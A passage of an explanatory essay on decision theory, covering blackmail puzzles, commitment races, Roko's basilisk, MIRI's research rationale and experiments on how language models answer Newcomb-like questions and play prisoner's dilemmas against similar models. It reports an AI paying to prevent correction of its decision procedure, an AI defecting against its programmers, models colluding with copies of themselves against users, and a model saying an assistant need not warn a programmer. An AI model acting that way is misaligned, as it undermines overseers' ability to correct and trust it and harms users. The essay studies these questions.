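The letter explains all this. Suppose it arrives, and suppose that one house in a hundred has termites.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| You would refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

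An EDT agent that has received the letter reasons that if it pays, it certainly has no termites, and if it refuses, it certainly has them. Paying is therefore worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so it pays. But payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. A policy of paying only affects whether the letter arrives when the agent has termites or when it doesn't.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, and neither thinks paying would have got rid of the termites. They disagree about what else would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites thinks it would still have received the letter and the predictor would have been wrong, while an FDT agent thinks the letter would never have come.

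In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, an agent with investments in a company assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. If the agent follows EDT, a researcher who sends a letter of this kind can extract almost any amount below $150 million. An agent that pays will receive the letter 99.6% of the time.

Philosophers had long used the smoking lesion to make this sort of objection, but an EDT agent that knows its own cravings can answer it with the tickle defence. Self-knowledge doesn't help here. Even an agent that knows all its own desires and already expects to pay will still pay, because the letter ties its act to the termites. Choosing a policy before the letter comes would help, because at that point intending to pay is no evidence about termites, and refusing does better on the figures in the last column. So the case counts against EDT with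 updating, but not against the updateless version.

XOR blackmail also supports Lewis's old charge that EDT is a policy of managing the news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because FDT and other rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, FDT and EDT disagree. The example reached a wider philosophical audience when the *Journal of Philosophy* published a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

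### Blackmailers who do not look first

The table for the publishing program assumes that the blackmailer's threat depends on what the victim would do. Let s be the chance that she threatens someone who would pay and r the chance that she threatens someone who would refuse. An FDT agent refuses only if

r × $1,000,000 < s × $1,000

so she must be a thousand times more likely to threaten payers. If she ignores predictions and threatens everybody, r equals s and the FDT agent pays, as a CDT agent would. The theory doesn't recommend refusing all blackmail, only refusing when refusal would have kept the blackmailer away.

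That gives a clever blackmailer a reason not to check how her victims would respond. She might build a machine that threatens everyone, destroy the controls, and then show it to her victims. Whether an FDT agent should pay depends on why she built it. If she built it because she expected people to give in to such machines, the agent should refuse, since a policy of refusing would have removed her reason to build it. If she would have built it anyway, the agent should pay. She therefore gains by seeming stubborn or mad, and her victim has to guess how she reasons from whatever evidence she lets him see.

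One can treat their two policies as moves in a game. The first amount in each cell is the blackmailer's.

| | Victim pays | Victim refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten everyone | $1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |
| Threaten only those who would pay | $1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |

There are two stable outcomes. If the blackmailer is certain to threaten everyone, her target does best to pay, and she has no reason to change. If he is certain to refuse, she does best to threaten only people who would pay, and he has no reason to change. Each prefers the outcome in which the other adapts. If neither adapts, each loses a million dollars.

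A reputation for refusing threats is useless against an adversary who isn't bargaining. Soares and Levinstein's "Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from such a case. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted whether you would stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and he will go wherever he predicted you would be. His predictions are perfect, and you value your life at $1,000. An FDT agent sees that Death will find it in either city, so it stays and saves the dollar. A CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so fleeing looks better the more it expects to stay, and staying looks better the more it expects to flee. On one well-known treatment, its deliberation settles at a 50.05% chance of staying.

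In the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version, fleeing is free and someone offers to sell you, for $1, a coin that even Death can't predict. Tossing it to choose a city gives you a 50% chance of survival, yet a CDT agent turns it down. The agent calculates that one city or the other always offers at least an even chance of escape, worth $500, while the coin is worth $499 after its price. EDT and FDT agents buy it. Being unpredictable helps them here, whereas the man who refuses blackmail is safe only because the blackmailer can predict what he will do.

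### The problems Yudkowsky could not solve

Yudkowsky had already identified the gap in his theory in July 2009, a month before he explained it on LessWrong. Someone on the Singularity Institute's summer project had asked for a piece of its AI research that an outsider could work on. Yudkowsky wrote that the answer was almost always no, but that he could think of one exception, and he posted a list of decision problems for which he had no general theory. The list included the counterfactual mugging and two problems about agents who adapt to one another.

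One of these, from Robin Hanson, has ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing, and keep a quarter each. All six in the new majority are better off. But two of those with an eighth can then join the four who have just lost everything, and all six can take a sixth each. Every majority can be broken up this way.

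Hanson had drawn the hopeful conclusion that if a constitution governed a society of humans and AIs, the AIs could never agree to cut the humans out, because some other coalition would always undo the bargain. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this. He wanted a theory of what consistent agents would do in such a situation, partly so that he could prove they would throw the old constitution away.

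The remaining problem matters most for blackmail. He wrote that TDT worked only when another agent's decision could be treated as a function of your choice alone. This is true of Omega, the hitchhiker's driver, and a blackmailer who simply predicts whether you will pay. But another agent might cooperate only if you would cooperate exactly when it does, and you might be applying a similar condition to it. Each decision then depends on how the other depends on it, and he knew how to stop this regress only when the two positions were symmetrical.

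A commenter replied that programs able to refer to their own code could also handle the asymmetric cases, as long as everyone accepted some procedure as a fair way to divide the gains. The commenter thought fairness was the hard part. Later work on programs that search for proofs about each other partly supports this, because it dealt with the regress in the prisoner's dilemma but left the players to bargain when several outcomes were good. This is a problem in blackmail cases, where the blackmailer and her victim are very unlikely to agree on a fair division.

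### When it hurts to know more

The better reasoner can lose such a contest, as it does in a version of Newcomb's problem devised by Gary Drescher. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. Before choosing, the agent works out what the predictor has done, so it no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice. It then takes both boxes, because doing so brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

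*Agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, one based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. Both use two proof systems, Peano arithmetic and the stronger ZFC (the usual foundation of set theory), which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no proof, it takes both boxes.

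In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so the agent can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it does. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The agent can't prove that anything yields more, so it takes one box and gets the money.

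The other version swaps the two systems' roles. The predictor's search is limited and the agent's is not, so the agent can follow the predictor's search to the end.

- If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both.
- If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both.

A short proof in ZFC covers both possibilities. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

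One commenter thought two-boxing might be correct here, since the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor's are consistent. But the commenter found it worrying that the agent could prove that one-boxing would yield nothing but not that it would yield a million.

Another reader, writing elsewhere, compared Drescher's problem to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because the agent knows what is in the box before it chooses. A UDT agent facing transparent boxes evaluates its policies as though it had not looked. In Drescher's problem, however, the agent has calculated the contents, and UDT has no rule for disregarding a calculation. The agent would have done better to choose its policy before working out what the predictor would do.

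### Racing to commit

A blackmail victim is in a similar position. If he works out in detail what the blackmailer will do, and finds that she will threaten him however he would respond, he will pay. If she can foresee this from a general knowledge of how he thinks, she has good reason to be a blackmailer who makes the threat regardless. He would have been safer if he had decided to refuse before he thought about her at all, provided that she then took his refusal into account.

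An agent can commit first without acting earlier in time. Omega fills the boxes before you choose, but it has to work out your choice to fill them, so your decision comes first in the order of reasoning. Similarly, a blackmailer who makes a threat on Monday may be responding to a refusal that her victim won't give until Friday. If the victim instead considers on Friday what that kind of blackmailer would have done on Monday, and adapts to it, he has let the blackmailer go first. Even two agents who never meet can compete to go first, because an agent goes first whenever the other takes its policy as given.

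Writers on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, later called such a contest a commitment race. They feared that capable agents would see the advantage of committing early and do so before thinking much about anyone else. If both sides do this in the blackmail game, the blackmailer may be certain to threaten everyone while the target is certain to refuse, and each loses a million dollars. An agent that commits early also knows less, so it might bind itself to reject an offer that it would later have thought fair.

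A victim might avoid that outcome with a more careful commitment, such as refusing only blackmailers who would have left a refuser alone. But the blackmailer can also set a condition and back down only for victims who would have refused whatever she did. This leads back to the regress in Yudkowsky's list.

One commenter in a later discussion doubted that any general argument could favour the victim. If someone proved that an agent can always protect itself from blackmail by committing, the same proof with the roles exchanged would show that a blackmailer can always succeed by committing. The commenter guessed that two very advanced agents would recognise the symmetry and compromise, but disliked where this might lead when only one of them could make threats. The symmetry argument is a good reason to distrust a blanket claim that FDT or UDT defeats extortion. A narrower claim about particular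 cases could still hold, because real blackmailers and victims differ in what they know and in how much they would lose if a threat failed.

### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, a LessWrong user, applied these ideas to an AI that did not yet exist. His post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might commit itself to punishing people who had known it was possible but had not worked to create it. Although the AI could not affect the past, people who foresaw the punishment might help to build the AI sooner, much as the hitchhiker's driver acts on a payment that has not happened yet. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look, because the threat was supposed to apply only to people who had heard of it.

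The argument needs all of these premises:

1. A superintelligence will exist and will want to have existed sooner.
2. It will be able to punish the people who failed to help, or simulations of them that they have reason to care about.
3. People who live before it can predict its policy well enough for their behaviour to depend on what that policy really is.
4. It will carry out the punishment even though the help can no longer come.
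5. People who expect the punishment will give in.
6. No other possible agent gives them an equal reason to do the opposite.

Carrying out the punishment is the obvious difficulty. By the time the AI exists, punishing anyone uses resources and gains it nothing. An AI that follows CDT would not bother, and neither would one that began with CDT and rewrote itself, since people formed their expectations before it could influence them. The AI would have to follow something like TDT or UDT. Even then, punishment must be worth its cost. Let h₁ be the chance that people help if the AI's policy is to punish, h₀ the chance if its policy is not to, V the value of their help, and c the cost of punishing. A policy of punishing is worthwhile only if

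(h₁ − h₀) × V > c

For a benevolent AI, c includes the suffering it would inflict. The AI also has to expect h₁ to be higher than h₀, which depends on what people can know about it. Unlike Omega, which can examine your program, people in 2010 could not examine the program of a future superintelligence. What they imagine about such a machine may frighten them, but they will imagine the same thing whether or not the real one would punish them. Its actual policy therefore doesn't affect what they do, and h₁ equals h₀.

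Refusal also removes the incentive to punish, because an AI gains nothing from a policy of punishing people who would not help under threat, just as the blackmailer leaves refusers alone. This reply again fails against an AI that would punish people regardless. But such an AI isn't using the threat to get help, which was the only reason Roko's argument gave for expecting punishment.

The premise about punishing simulations relies on the argument that you may be a simulation, or on you caring what happens to a copy of you. If you reject that argument and don't care about the copy, you have nothing to fear from an AI that appears after your death.

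The premise about other agents is also weak. For every AI that would punish people for not helping, one can imagine another that would punish them for helping, or reward those who ignored the threat. LessWrong users proposed such counterparts, including a superintelligence built to prevent the basilisk. As with No-mega, the possibilities cancel unless there is a reason to think one more likely. Critics have often compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, which faces the same objection because a believer in one god risks offending another. Even if people are more likely to build an AI that is glad to exist than one that resents existing, it doesn't follow that the AI would be more likely to punish anyone.

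Yudkowsky responded angrily, called Roko an "idiot", deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. Many later accounts took this as proof that he believed the argument, and his description of it as "a genuinely dangerous thought" encouraged that reading. In an August 2014 Reddit comment he rejected the argument, saying that a friendly AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment once it existed and that acausal blackmail would require knowledge of the future agent that humans don't have. He banned the subject because Roko had reported someone having nightmares about the idea, and because some variant of the argument might work. He gave his fullest explanation four years after the event, but it fits what he did at the time, since one can suppress an argument as a hazard without accepting its conclusion.

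Roko's own position also differed from the legend. According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, Roko had offered the scenario as a reason not to build such an AI. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

The ban brought the post far more attention than it would otherwise have had. In 2014 a Slate column called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and in 2018 Elon Musk met the singer Grimes through a joke about it. Stories of widespread panic on LessWrong seem to have been exaggerated. The writer Gwern, a long-standing user, said that only a few people there took the basilisk very seriously, and that the people who confidently described its victims didn't know any.

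A few people were seriously affected by ideas of this kind. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her for trying to save the world. This is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat, which targeted people who did not try hard enough.

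## Whether designers of AI systems need these theories

The Singularity Institute worked on these problems because it expected someone to build a machine that would make important decisions by itself. A person with a mistaken view of Newcomb's problem does little harm, but a machine much smarter than people might do a great deal if it followed a bad decision rule. Yudkowsky had argued from the start that such a machine could also rewrite the rule. Critics doubt that this research helps the people who build real AI systems. Whether they are right depends on the reason given for doing it.

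### The reasons MIRI gave

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research agenda. The agenda covers how to build a machine that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure that the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Decision theory falls under the first of these topics, along with logical uncertainty, modelling a world that contains the modeller, and trusting a successor more intelligent than oneself.

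One reason for studying decision theory was that the builder of an AI system has to specify how it chooses. This requires defining what would happen if the system acted differently, which raises the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the extended version of a 2015 conference paper, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that people who can't say what the best decision is in theory are "probably not ready to construct heuristics" for finding it in practice.

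Soares and Fallenstein also argued that a powerful machine with a bad decision procedure could cause a catastrophe, and that testing would not be enough to prevent it. In 2002 Bird and Layzell tried to produce an electronic oscillator with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by mutation and selection. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent machine to find stranger solutions than this, in situations its programmers had never imagined.

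According to Soares and Fallenstein, AI may not need a better decision theory to be clever, since ordinary causal reasoning seems "powerful enough to support smarter-than-human intelligent systems". They feared that people would build such systems and only then find that the systems behaved badly in Newcomb-like situations, even with the right goals.

The last reason was that studying ideal agents clears up confusion about what good reasoning is. The agenda illustrates this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in algebra follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can complete that search, but programmers who understood it could say what their shortcuts were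 meant to approximate. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave a similar explanation in 2018, writing that the purpose was to fill gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning, not to make AI systems follow some decision theory.

The argument from confusion is the most modest of the three and the hardest to refute. It could be sound even if nobody ever builds an agent that runs UDT. But the comparison with chess makes the task look easier than it is, because everyone agreed on what counted as winning when Shannon wrote, whereas decision theorists disagree about what counts as the best decision. Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice has often come before theory, and claim only that certain theoretical insights must come first when mistakes could kill people.

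They expected that most of the work of making AI safe would have to wait until people had designs for smarter-than-human systems, and they did not say that decision theory was the largest part of that work. Meanwhile, they chose topics that few others were studying, that people could make progress on immediately, and that would be risky to leave to the machines.

### Whether a capable agent would correct its own theory

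A natural objection is that an intelligent machine would detect its own bad decisions and improve how it decides. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a machine using CDT or EDT would remove many of its faults. But a machine using CDT would rewrite itself only to improve outcomes that the rewriting can causally affect, so it would leave some faults in place. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call retro blackmail.

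An AI that trades on the stock market has become rich. A researcher has stolen a copy of its original source code and can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After the theft but before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse to pay.

| | Researcher expects payment | Researcher expects refusal |
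|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | −$100 million | $0 |
| Rewrite the code to refuse | −$150 million | $0 |

The researcher bases his forecast on the original code, which nothing the AI does now can affect. An AI that follows CDT therefore treats the forecast as fixed. It concludes that rewriting its code never helps and may cost it $50 million, so it leaves the code alone. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus and collects the money. If the AI is certain that the virus is coming, it would even pay up to $49 million to stop someone from installing the fix.

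A causal theorist will deny that the AI has overlooked anything, since it chose correctly by its own standard. This is a problem for the objection because a machine corrects faults according to its own standard, which may differ from its designers'. The example also connects decision theory with the separate problem of keeping a machine correctable. If people could always change a machine's decision procedure later, they would have less need to get it right at first, but this machine would give up resources to prevent the change.

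Designers might instead ask the machine to work out which decision theory humans would choose if they had more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein reply that designers would already have to trust the machine to make that decision well, and they are not sure present knowledge is enough even for this. In the agenda they make the same point about probability. One could ask a machine to find better approximations to Bayesian reasoning, but it would have been much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anyone understood probability theory.

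Someone content with CDT would also need to develop it further. CDT treats the agent's act as a single node in a graph, but the act comes from many transistors, which can break. If some choices take more computation than others and the agent might overheat, how it reaches a decision affects the result, and a graph with one node for the act leaves this out.

These replies are good reasons not to assume that a machine will repair itself. They are weaker reasons to finish decision theory first, because they don't show that researchers can finish it. The 2025 theorems about agents with no motive to rewrite themselves still require unrealistic assumptions.

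### Systems that nobody writes from a rule

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve its goals, and a tool, which reports what it has calculated and leaves people to act. A program that plans a route for a driver is a tool. If advanced AI consisted of tools, it seems that the people using them, rather than the AI, would have to decide whether to pay a blackmailer.

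Building only tools would remove some of the danger, but designers would still need some of the theory. A tool that recommends a plan has to estimate what would happen if someone followed it, and other people may be able to predict its recommendation. Companies also now sell systems that are more than tools, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf and deal with other such systems.

A stronger objection is based on how developers build these systems. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a designer who first defines the ideal decision and then writes a program to approximate it. Language model developers instead train a network on large amounts of text and then adjust it with further training. They don't enter a formula for expected utility, so there is no line of code where they could replace CDT with FDT.

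This is a serious difficulty for the claim that a builder must specify a decision procedure. It is less serious for the argument about harm, since training can produce an agent that reliably pays blackmailers whether or not anyone chose that behaviour. But a developer who wants to prevent this needs something different from what MIRI set out to provide. She has to find out how her model behaves when someone predicts its actions, decide how she wants it to behave, and know which training would produce that behaviour. A theory can help her decide what behaviour she wants, but the other two tasks require experiments.

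### How rare the problem cases are

Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons why these problems matter even though Omega does not exist and people seldom meet exact copies of themselves. First, a definition of the best decision should cover extreme cases, which are useful for finding its faults. Second, the other party need not be a perfect copy or predictor, as with the opponent who matches the agent's choice 80% of the time. They thought that an AI's own programmers might be in a similar position, since the programmers know how it works and may be able to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. An AI that treats their prediction as fixed will defect, and the programmers will expect it to.

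Copies have become more common since then. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that interacting AI agents often run on the same family of models, and sometimes on the same system, because users tend to choose from the few most capable models. Even models from different companies make similar errors. An economist can usually assume that two firms decide independently, but that assumption is much less safe when both firms have delegated the decision to the same model.

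Still, two agents that share a model are rarely exact twins. They may have different instructions, different software around the model, and different information. Designers also have other ways to get them to cooperate. For instance, if two agents can sign a contract that penalizes defection, each has a causal reason to keep it, and neither needs an acausal theory. The theories matter most when similar agents can't make binding agreements, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

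### Second thoughts about the theories

A game due to Slepnev, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, should make a designer hesitate to use UDT even if she accepts all of this. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts well, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and adapt. Because the agent does foresee it, it writes 1 and gets $1, while the human gets $9.

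Dai himself came to doubt that his theory was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggested that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had told them that this line of thought uncovered many new problems where they had previously seen one. He added that the complaint was probably unfair, because he had read drafts of MIRI's papers and did not remember objecting. UDT had at first seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

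His list of open problems includes the definition of logical counterfactuals, the race to commit first, and the population in which a few CDT agents do better than the TDT agents around them. Two other items matter for anyone who wants to apply the theory:

- UDT assumes that an agent's preferences are about the world as a whole. People also seem to have preferences about themselves in particular.
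- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which turns its correlation with other agents into a mathematical question. People can't do this. A language model doesn't normally have its own network among its inputs either.

A commenter disagreed with Dai's pessimism, arguing that none of the old formal versions of UDT was right but that later mathematical work had largely justified the intuition behind it. The commenter also thought it was a mistake to expect one theory to win every game. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. A rock never swerves, so any sensible driver swerves for it, and the rock gets the best outcome. Two ideal drivers would have to settle the matter symmetrically, perhaps by tossing a coin, so each would do worse on average than the rock.

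Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory. He asked why a CDT agent that is doing well among TDT agents should regard UDT as an improvement. The commenter proposed agents that begin by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what it asks for. With three players, the result may depend on how fast each one lowers its demands. The commenter withdrew some earlier claims during the discussion, and Dai remained reluctant to rule out that UDT had been a wrong turn.

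Dai's verdict is a strong reason not to build UDT into a machine. It is a weaker objection to the idea that the research removes confusion, because studying a confused subject may well uncover more problems at first. But that defence can't hold indefinitely if the research produces no answers. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any problem on his list, and by then he had mostly left decision theory to work on the nature of philosophical reasoning.

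In January 2024, MIRI also announced a change of direction, saying that it expected to prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It believed that work on making AI safe was advancing too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, and it wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced systems. This was a judgement about how much time was left, so it does not settle whether the work on decision theory was worth doing. Soares and Fallenstein had already considered that people might build smarter-than-human machines before anyone understood decision theory well enough.

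### What language models answer

Developers can now test how trained systems respond to Newcomb-like problems, using a dataset of questions that Oesterheld and several colleagues released in 2024. The dataset measures competence and preference separately, because a model can correctly identify what EDT and CDT recommend without its answers favouring either. Among the models they tested, the more competent ones tended to give answers more favourable to EDT.

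Anthropic used the dataset in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports tests done before the model's release. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) quotes the relevant section. Anthropic wanted to learn how future models might deal with copies of themselves. It reasoned that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with one another without any contact, which could worsen some risks but also make beneficial cooperation easier. It found the same trend as before. Mowshowitz describes a graph in which the models fall almost on a straight line, and those that understand decision theory better give more answers that favour EDT.

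The test does not seem to have become routine. No section on decision theory appears in the table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published earlier that April, or in that of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in late May.

Mowshowitz suspected that the trend showed more capable models moving towards something other than EDT, and that a test built to distinguish EDT from CDT could only measure this badly. He reported that Opus 4.7 says no when asked outright whether it endorses EDT. One of the dataset's makers replied that EDT and FDT nearly always give the same answer on these questions, so the graph is consistent with a move towards either. Yudkowsky suggested checking whether a model takes one box but also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, which would agree with FDT on both. But the dataset contains very few problems like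 the smoking lesion, because of the tickle defence.

Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT over several runs.

| Kind of question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT, its updateless version and FDT all agree | 13 |
| EDT differs from both updateless theories | 2 |
| The question mentions EDT by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Most of the model's departures from EDT were on questions where EDT and FDT agree, which is not what one would expect if it had been following FDT. In one, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, the model in effect chose not to smoke, although both theories (with the tickle defence) recommend smoking. So the model seems to lean towards a family of answers without following any of these theories consistently. The numbers are small, and the dataset's makers were considering more questions to measure updatelessness separately.

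Cooper left out sixteen further questions because they test more than a preference for one theory. In one, a programmer's assistant notices that a training program will make an AI agent behave more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered in all four runs that the assistant did not have to warn the programmer. This counts as an answer for CDT, but a supporter of EDT could give the same answer if she thought the programmer didn't need to know.

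Such answers show how a model responds to a described puzzle, but not whether it would recognise a similar situation during a task or act on its stated view. The model's training data also probably included writing about these puzzles. A preference for one box may come from weighing the arguments or merely from repeating the views of people who write about the subject online. Answering Anthropic's question about how models will treat their copies requires tests in which the models make choices.

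### How language models play

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each score. With no mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time.

| Model | As the similarity score rises |
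|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B | Goes from never cooperating to always cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at the highest scores |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

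The six models in the first two rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning for seventeen possible justifications. All the models they examined reasoned about maximising their own payoff, and hardly any mentioned the welfare of both players. Hofstadter's superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a follower of CDT would, and defected even when the score was 100%.

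Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most of these assumed that it would otherwise defect. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing, and let b be the score. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which makes defecting worth 3 − 2b and raises the threshold to 75%. When b is between 50% and 75%, the decision therefore depends on which assumption is used, and the score doesn't specify that.

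The models' choices also depend on what they take the score to be evidence of. In other trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or an exam of expert knowledge. In two control conditions it came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated in some cases when told that a score existed but was unavailable. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had never cooperated at the highest scores, did so often once the prompt named a test.

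This makes it hard to say that the models were following EDT, which gives no reason to cooperate based on a coin toss. Some of the models appear to have learned the form of the argument without checking whether its premises were true. They also cooperated less reliably when Kundu and colleagues described the score as measuring differences between the players instead of similarities, or put more than two players in the game.

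Kundu and colleagues then measured how similar five of the models really were, gave them the scores, and had them play one another. The average payoff is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The models averaged 1.73 when the scores were based on how often they gave the same answers to moral dilemmas, 1.43 with Newcomb-like questions, and 1.02 with the expert exam, on which their answers differed widely. The models mostly ignored where a score came from and cooperated more when it was higher, though a designer might have expected agreement about Newcomb-like problems to be the best basis for cooperation.

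In another version, the models judged the similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations. They usually found one another very similar, even on the exam where their answers disagreed. They cooperated more, and the average payoff with exam-based scores rose from 1.02 to 1.62, although their evidence of similarity was worse. An agent that overestimates how much others resemble it will cooperate with opponents who defect, as the TDT programs did in Dai's game.

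In separate 2026 experiments that Kundu and colleagues cite, researchers told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other player to share its reasoning, not on whether both players were the same model. This is closer to what TDT and FDT recommend, since under those theories a model's name matters only as evidence about the computation it runs.

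All of these games are short and artificial, and the points have no real value. The games are still more informative about behaviour than a questionnaire, and they show that the same written situation can lead current models to opposite choices. This matters for safety. Kundu and colleagues, like Levine, warn of collusion against users. Someone could also give a deployed agent a made-up similarity score to make it cooperate, then defect against it.
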